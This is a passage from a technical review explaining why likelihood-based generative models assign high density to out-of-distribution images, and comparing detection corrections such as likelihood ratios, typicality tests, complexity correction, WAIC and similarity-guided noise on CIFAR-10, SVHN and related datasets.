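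Overlap also allows an inaccurate model to detect out-of-distribution inputs better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted the samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it separated them from celebrity photographs better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against the first model's 0.96. They consider this an implausible consequence of the typicality account. The result seems a better argument against using density as a score than against typicality.

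Their most persuasive objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of sequences with about 75 heads. It leaves out the all-heads sequence, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so small size and high probability can't justify rejecting all heads in particular. A run of 100 heads looks suspicious because people can think of something that would make it likely, such as a two-headed coin.

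Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this point: for practically any score based on the training distribution, there is another distribution that cannot be distinguished from it by that score. Suppose the training data come from a round, two-dimensional Gaussian, and the unfamiliar data come from moving each point onto a diagonal line through the center while keeping its distance from the center. The log-densities of the moved points under the Gaussian have the same distribution as those of the training data, so neither density nor typicality can detect the change.

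### Entropy

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* explains the high densities by the lower entropy of simple data. Let P be the training distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model's density. Writing P(x) for the true density of the training data, the average log-density on those data is

E_P[log p(x)] = E_P[log P(x)] − E_P[log(P(x)/p(x))] = −H(P) − KL(P ‖ p)

The same steps for Q give −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p). Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

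E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

A negative result means the unfamiliar data have the higher average log-density. The KL terms measure how far each distribution is from the model, and for a good model together they raise the result. But if the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy than the training data, the entropy terms can outweigh the KL terms and make the result negative.

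In the Gaussian example from the variance analysis, this happens with a perfect model. P has variance 1 in every dimension, Q has variance 0.25, and p equals P.

| Term | Nats per dimension | Nats in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q ‖ p) | 0.318 | 977 |
| −KL(P ‖ p) | 0 | 0 |
| H(Q) − H(P) | −0.693 | −2,129 |
| Total | −0.375 | −1,152 |

The total matches the earlier direct calculation. If the two distributions are swapped, the KL and entropy terms both favor the training data, by a combined 1.5 nats per dimension. The account therefore predicts that the effect occurs in only one direction, as it does for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

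A difference in averages could come from a minority of images. *Entropic Issues* uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, to bound how often an unfamiliar input has a higher density than a familiar one. Let μ be the average advantage of an unfamiliar input over a familiar one, and σ² the variance of that advantage. If μ is positive, the unfamiliar input has the higher density in at least a fraction 1 − σ²/μ² of random pairs. In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,152 and σ² is 1,632, so this happens in more than 99.8% of pairs.

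The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for every model. Whether entropy is the main cause depends on the sizes of the terms, which are hard to estimate for images. *Entropic Issues* includes no experiments to measure them, but the bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 allow a rough guess. If a Glow model trained on each dataset achieved bits per dimension close to that dataset's entropy, the entropy gap would favor SVHN by about 1.41 bits per dimension, and the KL terms would favor CIFAR-10 by only 0.33.

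*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tested the entropy account more directly by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images and measuring their likelihood under Glow models of CIFAR-10 and of celebrity faces. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. The noise raised the images' entropy and reversed the likelihood ranking, as the account predicts. But it also made each pixel harder to predict from its neighbors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of the local patterns a flow has learned.

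### The choice of coordinates

An input's density depends on its representation. Under the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use, an invertible change of representation lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density is therefore an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar, however good the model is.

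Suppose a factory makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1, and the density of the side length s is 2s, so larger cubes are more common. An inspector could record the side length, the area of a face (s²) or the volume (s³).

| Side of cube | Density of the side | Density of the face area | Density of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

A detector that rejects low probability densities would reject the smallest cubes if the inspector records side lengths and the largest if the inspector records volumes. If the inspector records areas, all the cubes have the same probability density. The cubes are the same in each case, and so is the share of them in any range of sizes.

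Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any density that is positive throughout its region, and nearly any set of positive scores, some continuous and invertible change of coordinates makes the density of every point equal to its score. Knowing the distribution in the new coordinates doesn't rule out such changes. For data with at least two values per example, they construct a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of any two chosen points but leaves the distribution as it was. The construction spreads the data evenly over a cube, rotates a small area so that the two points trade places, and then undoes the spreading. The entropy stays the same, so the swap also makes a typicality test unreliable.

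Camera sensors, color processing and downsampling all change the coordinates in ways that have nothing to do with anomalies. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray. White covers a range of colors 1,000 times smaller than black does, so the two have the same density. A density test therefore rejects only the gray pixels, although the white ones stand out to a person.

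The argument shows that density is not guaranteed to reveal anomalies, but it explains the experiments poorly. It is consistent with any ranking, so it doesn't predict that simple images in particular will have high density in ordinary pixel coordinates. It also weakens the entropy account, because the entropy of a continuous distribution changes with the coordinates, while the KL divergence does not.

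### Features that all images share

The learned-feature account does predict which images gain. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what the coupling layers of a flow compute. They write the layer in an equivalent form:

a′ = exp(s(b)) · (a + t(b))

Here b is the part of the image that the layer leaves unchanged, and a is the part it transforms. The volume term increases with s, but the latent density decreases as a′ moves away from zero. The layer can therefore use a large s only if a + t(b) is close to zero, so −t(b) must be a good prediction of a. If the prediction errors are around 0.1, the layer can multiply them by 10 to bring them to a typical size of 1, which adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, per value. If the errors are around 0.01, it can multiply them by 100 and add 4.6 nats. An image therefore gets a high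 density when its pixels are easy to predict, regardless of what it depicts.

In a standard flow, many layers split the image in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbors of nearly the same color. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a flow that preceded Glow, on FashionMNIST and found that its layers predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothing. The scale s was largest in backgrounds and other areas of one color, which are common in images of house numbers and digits.

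Hiding half of the image from each layer did not solve the problem. Each layer had to predict the top half from the bottom half or the reverse. The first layer failed, as expected, but the next two reproduced the hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing can't infer the top half of a digit from the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer had learned to decode it.

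Changes that blocked these shortcuts improved detection. One sequence of masks forced information about any part of the image through several layers before the flow could use it to predict that part. Another change put a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute s and t. With either change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. The bottleneck lowered the likelihood of the digits without changing that of the clothing. The changes helped less for flows trained on celebrity faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

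Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, reached the same conclusion by comparing likelihoods across models. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a large collection of small web photographs. The models ranked images by likelihood almost identically, even when one was trained on house numbers and another on animals and vehicles. The table shows how closely other quantities tracked the likelihoods of ordinary Glow models. The last two rows use images that combine the amplitudes of one image's spatial frequencies with the phases of another's. Each combined image looks like the one that supplied the phases.

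| Compared with the likelihood from an ordinary Glow | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Likelihood from a Glow trained on another of the four datasets | Above 0.96 |
| Likelihood from small Glows trained on patches of 8 × 8 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Score based only on how much each pixel differs from its neighbors | Above 0.83 |
| Mixed image against the image that supplied its amplitudes | Above 0.8 |
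| Mixed image against the image that supplied its phases | Below 0.05 |

The likelihood therefore depends mostly on local texture and hardly at all on the objects in the picture. The network's design contributes to this. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a FashionMNIST Glow with fully connected layers, the fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

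Another experiment counts against explanations based on high dimension alone. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and trained RealNVP on its 1,792 features instead of the 3,072 pixel values. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.06 to more than 0.99 for a flow trained on celebrity faces, and from 0.06 to 0.73 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The data were still high-dimensional, but the features described what the images contained.

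This account fits the finding that blurring a photograph raises its likelihood and adding noise lowers it. It can also explain the results for PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. The evidence is weaker for diffusion models and continuous flows, which have no coupling layers. Kamkari and colleagues point out that neither set of experiments shows why diffusion models assign high densities to the same images.

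### A little misplaced probability

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models misestimate the density of the unfamiliar images. Nobody would expect even infinitely many samples from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 to include a house number, so the true density of house numbers under that distribution should be zero. They use a simple calculation to answer the objection that a model with this error should sometimes generate house numbers.

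Suppose the training distribution gives equal probability to a million images, and the unfamiliar set contains 10,000 others. A model moves 1% of its probability from the first group to the second. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, and each familiar image has only 0.99 in a million. Each unfamiliar image is therefore more likely than each familiar one, although the model generates unfamiliar images only 1% of the time. This shift lowers the average log-probability of familiar images by 0.01 nats. If the unfamiliar set had only 100 images, moving 0.01% would have the same effect on their ranking and lower the average by only 0.0001 nats. Neither the training loss nor a look at the samples would reveal such an error.

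In the original experiment on real images, SVHN images had about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of CIFAR-10 images. By the same reasoning, they must occupy a region at least that many times smaller. The region would need to be only about 2.1 times narrower in each of 3,072 directions. Zhang and colleagues argue that such differences should be expected because far more arrangements of pixels produce a textured image than a smooth one.

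Training does little to prevent high densities on unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density has the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. Both have the same training loss, so the network's design has to determine which one training finds. The networks are capable of the better solution. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two clearly. But photographs of celebrities still had about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, so the flow had learned to reject SVHN images rather than unfamiliar images in general.

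The dispute with the typicality, entropy and coordinate accounts depends on whether the distributions overlap. If they don't, a perfect model gives house numbers zero density, and no change of coordinates can raise it. In the entropy decomposition, KL(Q ‖ p) becomes infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. *Entropic Issues* concedes that poor fit may be part of the problem, since real models give finite values. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise gives every image positive density, so they caution against assuming that the distributions are completely separate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

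But a little noise doesn't rescue the idea that a perfect model would fail on these images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a house number differs from the closest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 in every value. The log-density at the house number is then about

½ · 3,072 · (0.1/0.01)² = 153,600 nats

below the peak at that photograph. A noisy copy of the photograph is only about 1,536 nats below it. The distributions overlap, yet in pixel coordinates the perfect model would still rank the house number far lower. The Gaussian examples with variances of 1 and 0.25 behave differently because the unfamiliar data there lie in the middle of the training distribution. House numbers probably don't lie in the middle of a distribution of animals and vehicles in that sense, even if their average brightness and variance suggest it.

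### Thin regions of low dimension

Kamkari and colleagues describe the small volume geometrically. Images do not vary freely in all 3,072 directions. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change slightly and remain the same kind of image. Simple images tend to have a lower local intrinsic dimension, and a model can assign high density to a region around them so thin that it holds almost no probability.

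Their example is a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The familiar cloud has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third, like a sheet of paper. The unfamiliar cloud has σ in one direction and ε in the other two, like a wire. If the wire holds a small share δ of the probability, the density at its center relative to the center of the sheet is

(δ/(1 − δ)) · (σ/ε)

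With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the wire is about ten times as dense as the sheet, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from it. Each further direction in which the unfamiliar data do not vary would multiply the ratio by another 10,000.

The example also explains why the effect does not occur in reverse. If the unfamiliar data varied in more directions than the training data, high density over that larger region would add up to a high probability, and the model would generate those images. For flows trained on FashionMNIST, Kamkari and colleagues found that digits had higher likelihood than clothing but a lower estimated dimension, as the account predicts. Their dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of older methods, so the ranking of images by dimension is more reliable than the estimated values.

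Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues about overlap, and find it extremely plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But they reject poor fit as the cause of the high densities, because models also give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than their own samples. That finding seems to support poor fit instead. If a model matched its training distribution, its samples and its training images would have the same range of likelihoods, but the samples almost always had lower likelihood than the real in-distribution images too. This was true even for models of handwritten digits, which had seemed to work properly.

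Experiments by Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest a reason for this mismatch in flows. In real images of any kind, the part of the latent code that records fine detail is concentrated more tightly around zero than in the Gaussian from which the flow draws its samples, so real images get a higher latent density than the flow's samples do. Nalisnick and colleagues may have encountered the same mismatch in 2019. Their typicality test worked markedly better when they estimated the model's entropy from training images than from the model's own samples, although the two estimates would agree for a perfect model.

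### Which accounts fit together

The accounts differ in what they say about a perfect model and about which images should gain.

| Account | Could a perfect model fail too? | Unfamiliar images that gain density |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sets | Yes | Those closer to the densest point than normal samples are |
| Entropy | Yes, if the distributions overlap enough | Those with less variety |
| Coordinates | Yes, where the true density is positive | Any, depending on the coordinates |
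| Shared features | Not necessarily | Smooth ones with predictable pixels |
| Misplaced probability | Not if the distributions are separate | Those that fill a small volume |
| Low dimension | Not if the distributions are separate | Those that vary in few directions |

The explanations based on shared features, misplaced probability and low dimension are compatible, and together they are fairly complete. A network learns local patterns common to most images, so it gives high density to smooth images it was not trained on. Those images fill so little volume that the error hardly affects the training loss or the samples. Kamkari and colleagues likewise describe their work as complementary to the experiments on learned features. They disagree with Zhang and colleagues less than it seems, because both groups accept that a model can be good by the usual standards and still be badly wrong in a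 tiny region.

The real conflict is with the claim that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also assign higher densities to house numbers. That claim depends on an overlap between the two distributions that nobody has demonstrated, and it does not explain why changing a flow's masks or removing its convolutions can reverse the ranking. The ideas behind it are still useful, because all the accounts except the coordinate argument rely on the fact that a dense region can hold little probability, and the entropy decomposition also applies to faulty models. By the rough estimate above, the distance from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model was only about 0.33 bits per value. That distance would be infinite if the model were perfect and the distributions did not overlap, so the small value is a sign that the model had spread density over images it should have excluded.

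## Detection methods that correct or replace the raw likelihood

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on how well it fits the training distribution and how well it would fit some other source. A density model measures only the first, so every detector built on one must make an assumption about unfamiliar inputs. When the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the unfamiliar inputs, several corrections to the likelihood raise the AUROC from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Most of that gain disappears when the unfamiliar images are not simpler than the training images.

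### What Bayes' rule requires

If a share π of all inputs is familiar, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is OOD:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = ((1 − π)/π) · p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the density of the training distribution and p(x | OOD) is the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio cannot be inferred from p(x) alone. They add that the ratio, unlike p(x), does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

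In the earlier Gaussian example, each input had 3,072 values, with a variance of 1 for familiar data and 0.25 for unfamiliar data. The raw log-density was 1,152 nats higher for typical unfamiliar inputs than for typical familiar ones. But the log-ratio log p(x) − log p(x | OOD) is about +2,479 nats for a typical familiar input and −977 for a typical unfamiliar one, so a threshold at zero separates the two groups almost perfectly.

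Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, justify likelihood ratios with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests that reject a given share of familiar inputs, the test based on the ratio of p(x | in-distribution) to p(x | OOD) rejects the most unfamiliar ones, so no other score has a higher AUROC. They conclude that likelihood ratios are a principled method rather than a workaround for a flawed one. However, the lemma requires the true p(x | OOD), which nobody has, and the guarantee does not extend to a ratio that uses a poor substitute.

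Zhang and Wischik interpret several published scores as ratios with different substitutes for p(x | OOD). The simplest substitute is a constant, which gives the same ranking as raw density. Bishop proposed this constant in 1994 to express the idea that novel inputs could be anywhere. The table also covers methods that do not use an explicit ratio.

| Score | What it assumes about unfamiliar inputs |
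|---|---|
| Raw density | They are spread evenly over the input space |
| Typicality | Their log-densities differ from the training average in either direction |
| Ratio with a background model | They share the training data's background but not its content |
| Complexity correction | They follow the distribution implied by a file compressor |
| Disagreement among density models | Separately trained models give them different densities |
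| Ratio with a model of example outliers | They resemble the examples |

A classifier trained on equal numbers of familiar images and example outliers estimates the likelihood ratio directly, because its ideal output c satisfies c/(1 − c) = p(x | OOD)/p(x). Li and colleagues tried a version of this by adding a third class, "other", to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for that class. The classifier correctly placed bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

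### The typicality test

The test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 needs no model of the unfamiliar inputs. It takes a batch of M inputs and rejects the whole batch if

|(1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

H is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of −log p(x) over the training images. To set ε, they draw many random batches of M held-out familiar images, compute the left-hand side for each batch, and choose the value that 99% of the results fall below.

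Batches help because averaging reduces chance variation. Suppose the average log-densities of familiar and unfamiliar images differ by 1.5 standard deviations. Many single images from the two groups then have the same log-density. The average over 25 images has a fifth of the standard deviation, so the same gap equals 7.5 standard deviations. The table shows the share of batches that the test rejected with Glow models.

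| Trained on | Tested on | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These results assume that every image in a batch comes from the same source. If a batch contains one image of a house number and nine of animals, its average moves by only a tenth of the gap between the averages for the two kinds of image. The test is therefore better suited to a camera moved to a new street than to a stream with occasional odd images.

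Larger batches do not help if the two sets have the same average log-density. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images an average closer to H than that of new faces, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR-10 images and kept the faces. The outcome also depends on the model. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the test rejected only 1% of 25-image batches of printed letters with a PixelCNN, but 99% of two-image batches with a VAE.

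Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried a version for single images, which scores each image by the distance between its log-density and the average. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 on SVHN but fell from 0.621 to 0.458 on celebrity faces. (Their comparison with other methods lists 0.42 for the typicality test among the AUROCs, but that number is the share of two-image batches rejected.)

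Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present a batch test that uses more than one likelihood per input. Their model is built from sums and products of simple distributions, each covering some of the input values. The test compares the average likelihoods at many points inside the model with the values expected for familiar data, which can be computed exactly without held-out examples. It outperformed typicality on tabular data and handwritten digits, but so far it handles only discrete values.

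### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that each input consists of a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which are independent:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

In a picture of a shirt, the black surroundings would be the background and the shirt would be the semantic part. The background can dominate the likelihood. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. This favors handwritten digits, whose thin strokes leave most of the image black.

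Nobody has to separate the two parts by hand. The method has three steps:

1. Train a density model p on the familiar data.
2. Replace a random 10% to 20% of the values in each training input with other values, and train a second model p₀ of the same design on the result. The replacements should destroy the content but preserve the general statistics of the background.
3. Score each input by log p(x) − log p₀(x), and reject low scores.

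If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S) remains. AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues chose the share of replaced values using another unfamiliar set, grayscale versions of CIFAR-10, rather than SVHN.

A classifier trained to separate FashionMNIST images from their noisy copies had an AUROC of only 0.455 when tested against MNIST, although in theory it estimates the same ratio as the two density models. Ren and colleagues suggest that features that detect noise well may not generalize to other unfamiliar inputs. The density models must therefore succeed partly because of how they generalize to images neither was trained on.

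*Entropic Issues* offers a reason why ratios work. For unfamiliar data with distribution Q and any reference model r,

E_Q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p)

The entropy of Q, which raises the raw likelihood of simple images, cancels out. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, it does not cancel in the typicality test because that test accounts only for the entropy of the familiar data.

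Cancellation does not guarantee an improvement, however. *Resultant* (2024) works out how much the ratio adds to the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

gain = E_OOD[log p₀(x)] − E_ID[log p₀(x)]

The correction helps only if the background model gives the unfamiliar images higher density than the familiar ones. This is likely when the unfamiliar images are simpler, but when they are more complex, the correction may reduce a gap that already favored the familiar images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, also points out that in practice a user still has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

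Real photographs can also serve as outliers. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the reference model on a large collection of web images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the density model itself to give familiar images higher log-likelihood than outliers by a fixed margin. This raised the AUROC of their PixelCNN++ on SVHN from 0.158 to 0.758, which is still lower than the AUROC Ren and colleagues achieved without outlier images.

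### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues found that images that losslessly compress to larger files tend to get lower likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96. They also averaged random noise over blocks of increasing size, which makes it simpler without adding any content, and the likelihood rose with block size.

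Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per input value, from the model's own bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/D) · log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S means the image is unfamiliar. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per value under the model and 2.5 in a compressed file, while a photograph of a frog takes 3.5 and 4.5. The house number has the higher likelihood but also the higher S, −0.1 against −1.0, because the model improves on the compressor by less than it does for the frog. The score is a likelihood ratio in which the compressor serves as a general model of images, with each image's probability equal to 2 to the power of minus its file size in bits.

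The method requires no training beyond the density model, and the only setting to choose is the compressor. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using the FLIF compressor.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
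| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

Glow's results in the last two rows are weaker than they look, because Serrà and colleagues compared out-of-distribution images with the model's training images instead of with CIFAR-10 test images. The CIFAR-10 test images got an AUROC of 0.618 in the same comparison, when the ideal is 0.5. Some of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from detecting images the model had not trained on, regardless of their content.

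Detection performance can depend heavily on the choice of compressor. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, AUROC against MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Goodier and Campbell applied the complexity correction to diffusion models, whose likelihood bound depends on complexity in the same way. They report results comparable to the best generative detectors of 2023.

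### Disagreement among density models

Choi and colleagues train five density models with different starting weights and compute a score called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The mean and variance are taken over the five models, and a low score means the input is unfamiliar. An input with a high average log-density can still be rejected if its log-density varies too much across the models.

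In results compiled by Serrà and colleagues, WAIC distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 1.000 and from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.997. Choi and colleagues themselves found this puzzling, because in a test with simple Gaussian models, WAIC was highest at the center of the distribution, where samples almost never fall. It therefore shouldn't detect images that lie too close to the center. They traced the success to the flows' latent codes, whose distance from the origin varied more between models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 images.

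In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the performance that Choi and colleagues reported for WAIC. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 for WAIC on FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with the 0.766 that Choi and colleagues reported. Ren's and Choi's groups used different kinds of density model, which may explain part of the gap.

The formula also subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the ranking depends on the units. For example, a familiar image might have a mean log-density of −7,400 nats and a standard deviation of 10 across models, and a house number a mean of −5,100 and a standard deviation of 60. WAIC is then −7,500 for the familiar image and −8,700 for the house number, so the familiar image scores higher, as it should. If every log-density is first divided by 3,072, the number of values in the image, the variances become negligible and the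 house number scores higher, at −1.66 compared with −2.41.

### Likelihood regret, density of states and local dimension

Likelihood regret, a 2020 method for VAEs, optimizes the distribution over latent codes for a single image and measures how much the likelihood bound improves over the one given by the trained encoder's output. The encoder should already be close to optimal on familiar images, so a large improvement suggests an unfamiliar one. *Entropic Issues* counts this as a likelihood ratio, because both bounds concern the same image and its entropy cancels. The optimization has to run again for every input.

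Density-of-states methods extend typicality to several statistics. They compute quantities such as the log-likelihood and the latent density for each training image, fit a second, much simpler density model to those numbers, and reject inputs whose combination of values is rare. An image of a house number might have a log-likelihood and a latent density that are each ordinary but rarely occur together.

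Kamkari and colleagues use the local intrinsic dimension from their geometric explanation. Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high enough. It rejects a plain image in a thin region of high density because the dimension is too low, and a noisy image because the likelihood is too low. In principle the detector can catch both kinds of image, but it needs a reliable estimate of the dimension.

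### Scores from the path between image and noise

Diffusion models and continuous flows connect each image to noise through many intermediate steps, which provide information beyond the likelihood. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two diffusion methods that use those steps. MSMA records the model's estimated gradient of the log-density at each noise level along the path. DiffGuard turns the image into noise and back again and examines the result. Both rely on the assumption that an unfamiliar image will follow an unusual path or return changed.

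The assumption that a model reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly can fail. The Diffusion Transformer could often reconstruct unfamiliar textures, so a detector that relied on its reconstruction error would have classified those textures as in-distribution.

Cao and colleagues found that a continuous flow for speech synthesis also gave high likelihood to unfamiliar sounds. Their method takes one speech sound at a time, with the rest of the recording as context, and measures how the flow moves and deforms the space around that sound as it turns noise into speech. Examining sounds individually matters because one wrong sound barely changes the likelihood of a whole recording. On a benchmark of mispronounced words, these measures beat likelihood-based ones.

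### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

The 2026 paper *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, by Kim and Yoon, turns the entropy account into a detector. Noise raises an image's entropy and lowers its likelihood, so adding noise only to unfamiliar images would put the likelihoods in the right order. Since nobody knows in advance which images are unfamiliar, the method, SPEM, uses similarity as a guide:

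1. Pass every training image through a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, and store its features.
2. For a new image, find the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and any stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the image, where α is a constant, and use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.16. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

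Kim and Yoon then gave the flow the noise without the image, and AUROC was 0.994. The similarity λ alone reached 0.995. In the noise-only version, the new image affects the score only through λ, which sets the strength of the noise. The noise has 3,072 values, enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 1%, and the flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise. The flow therefore does little more than recover λ with a small error. All the information about familiarity came from the pretrained ResNet, and the noise-only version did not beat similarity alone on any of the ten pairs of datasets.

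Kim and Yoon draw a different lesson, that a flow's likelihoods depend more on entropy than on content. The experiment supports this too, but it also makes SPEM hard to recommend over its own similarity measure. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better, but argue that the flow can help when similarity is less reliable. To test this, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 0.76. SPEM with a flow trained on SVHN then reached 0.82, far below the 0.997 that the flow's plain likelihood reached alone.

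On corrupted handwritten digits, SPEM matched or beat similarity when the corruption clearly changed the entropy of the images. Similarity did better on geometric changes, which leave entropy nearly the same.

### Results in both directions

Kim and Yoon also compared several corrections on the same type of flow and tested each pair of datasets in both orders. The table gives AUROC, with the training set named first. "Combined statistics" is a method similar to density of states.

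| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.881 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.994 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.770 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.972 | 0.087 |
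| Combined statistics | 0.892 | 0.993 | 0.405 | 0.685 | 0.849 | 0.992 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The likelihood ratio follows the pattern that *Resultant* predicts. It improved on raw likelihood in the five dataset pairs that Kim and Yoon list as known failures and did worse in the five reversed pairs, far worse when a model trained on digits was tested on clothing. The complexity correction helped substantially only where SVHN was the unfamiliar set. It also failed when a model trained on digits was tested on clothing, although Serrà and colleagues had found it nearly perfect when a model trained on clothing was tested on more complex color photographs.

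Typicality worked well in both directions for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose likelihoods lie far apart, but not for CIFAR-10 and faces, whose likelihoods overlap. Only SPEM and similarity used alone did well in every column. Both depend on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which the other methods did not have, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of those features than for any way of correcting a likelihood.

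### Densities over learned features

The standard density score for features is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with features f, it is

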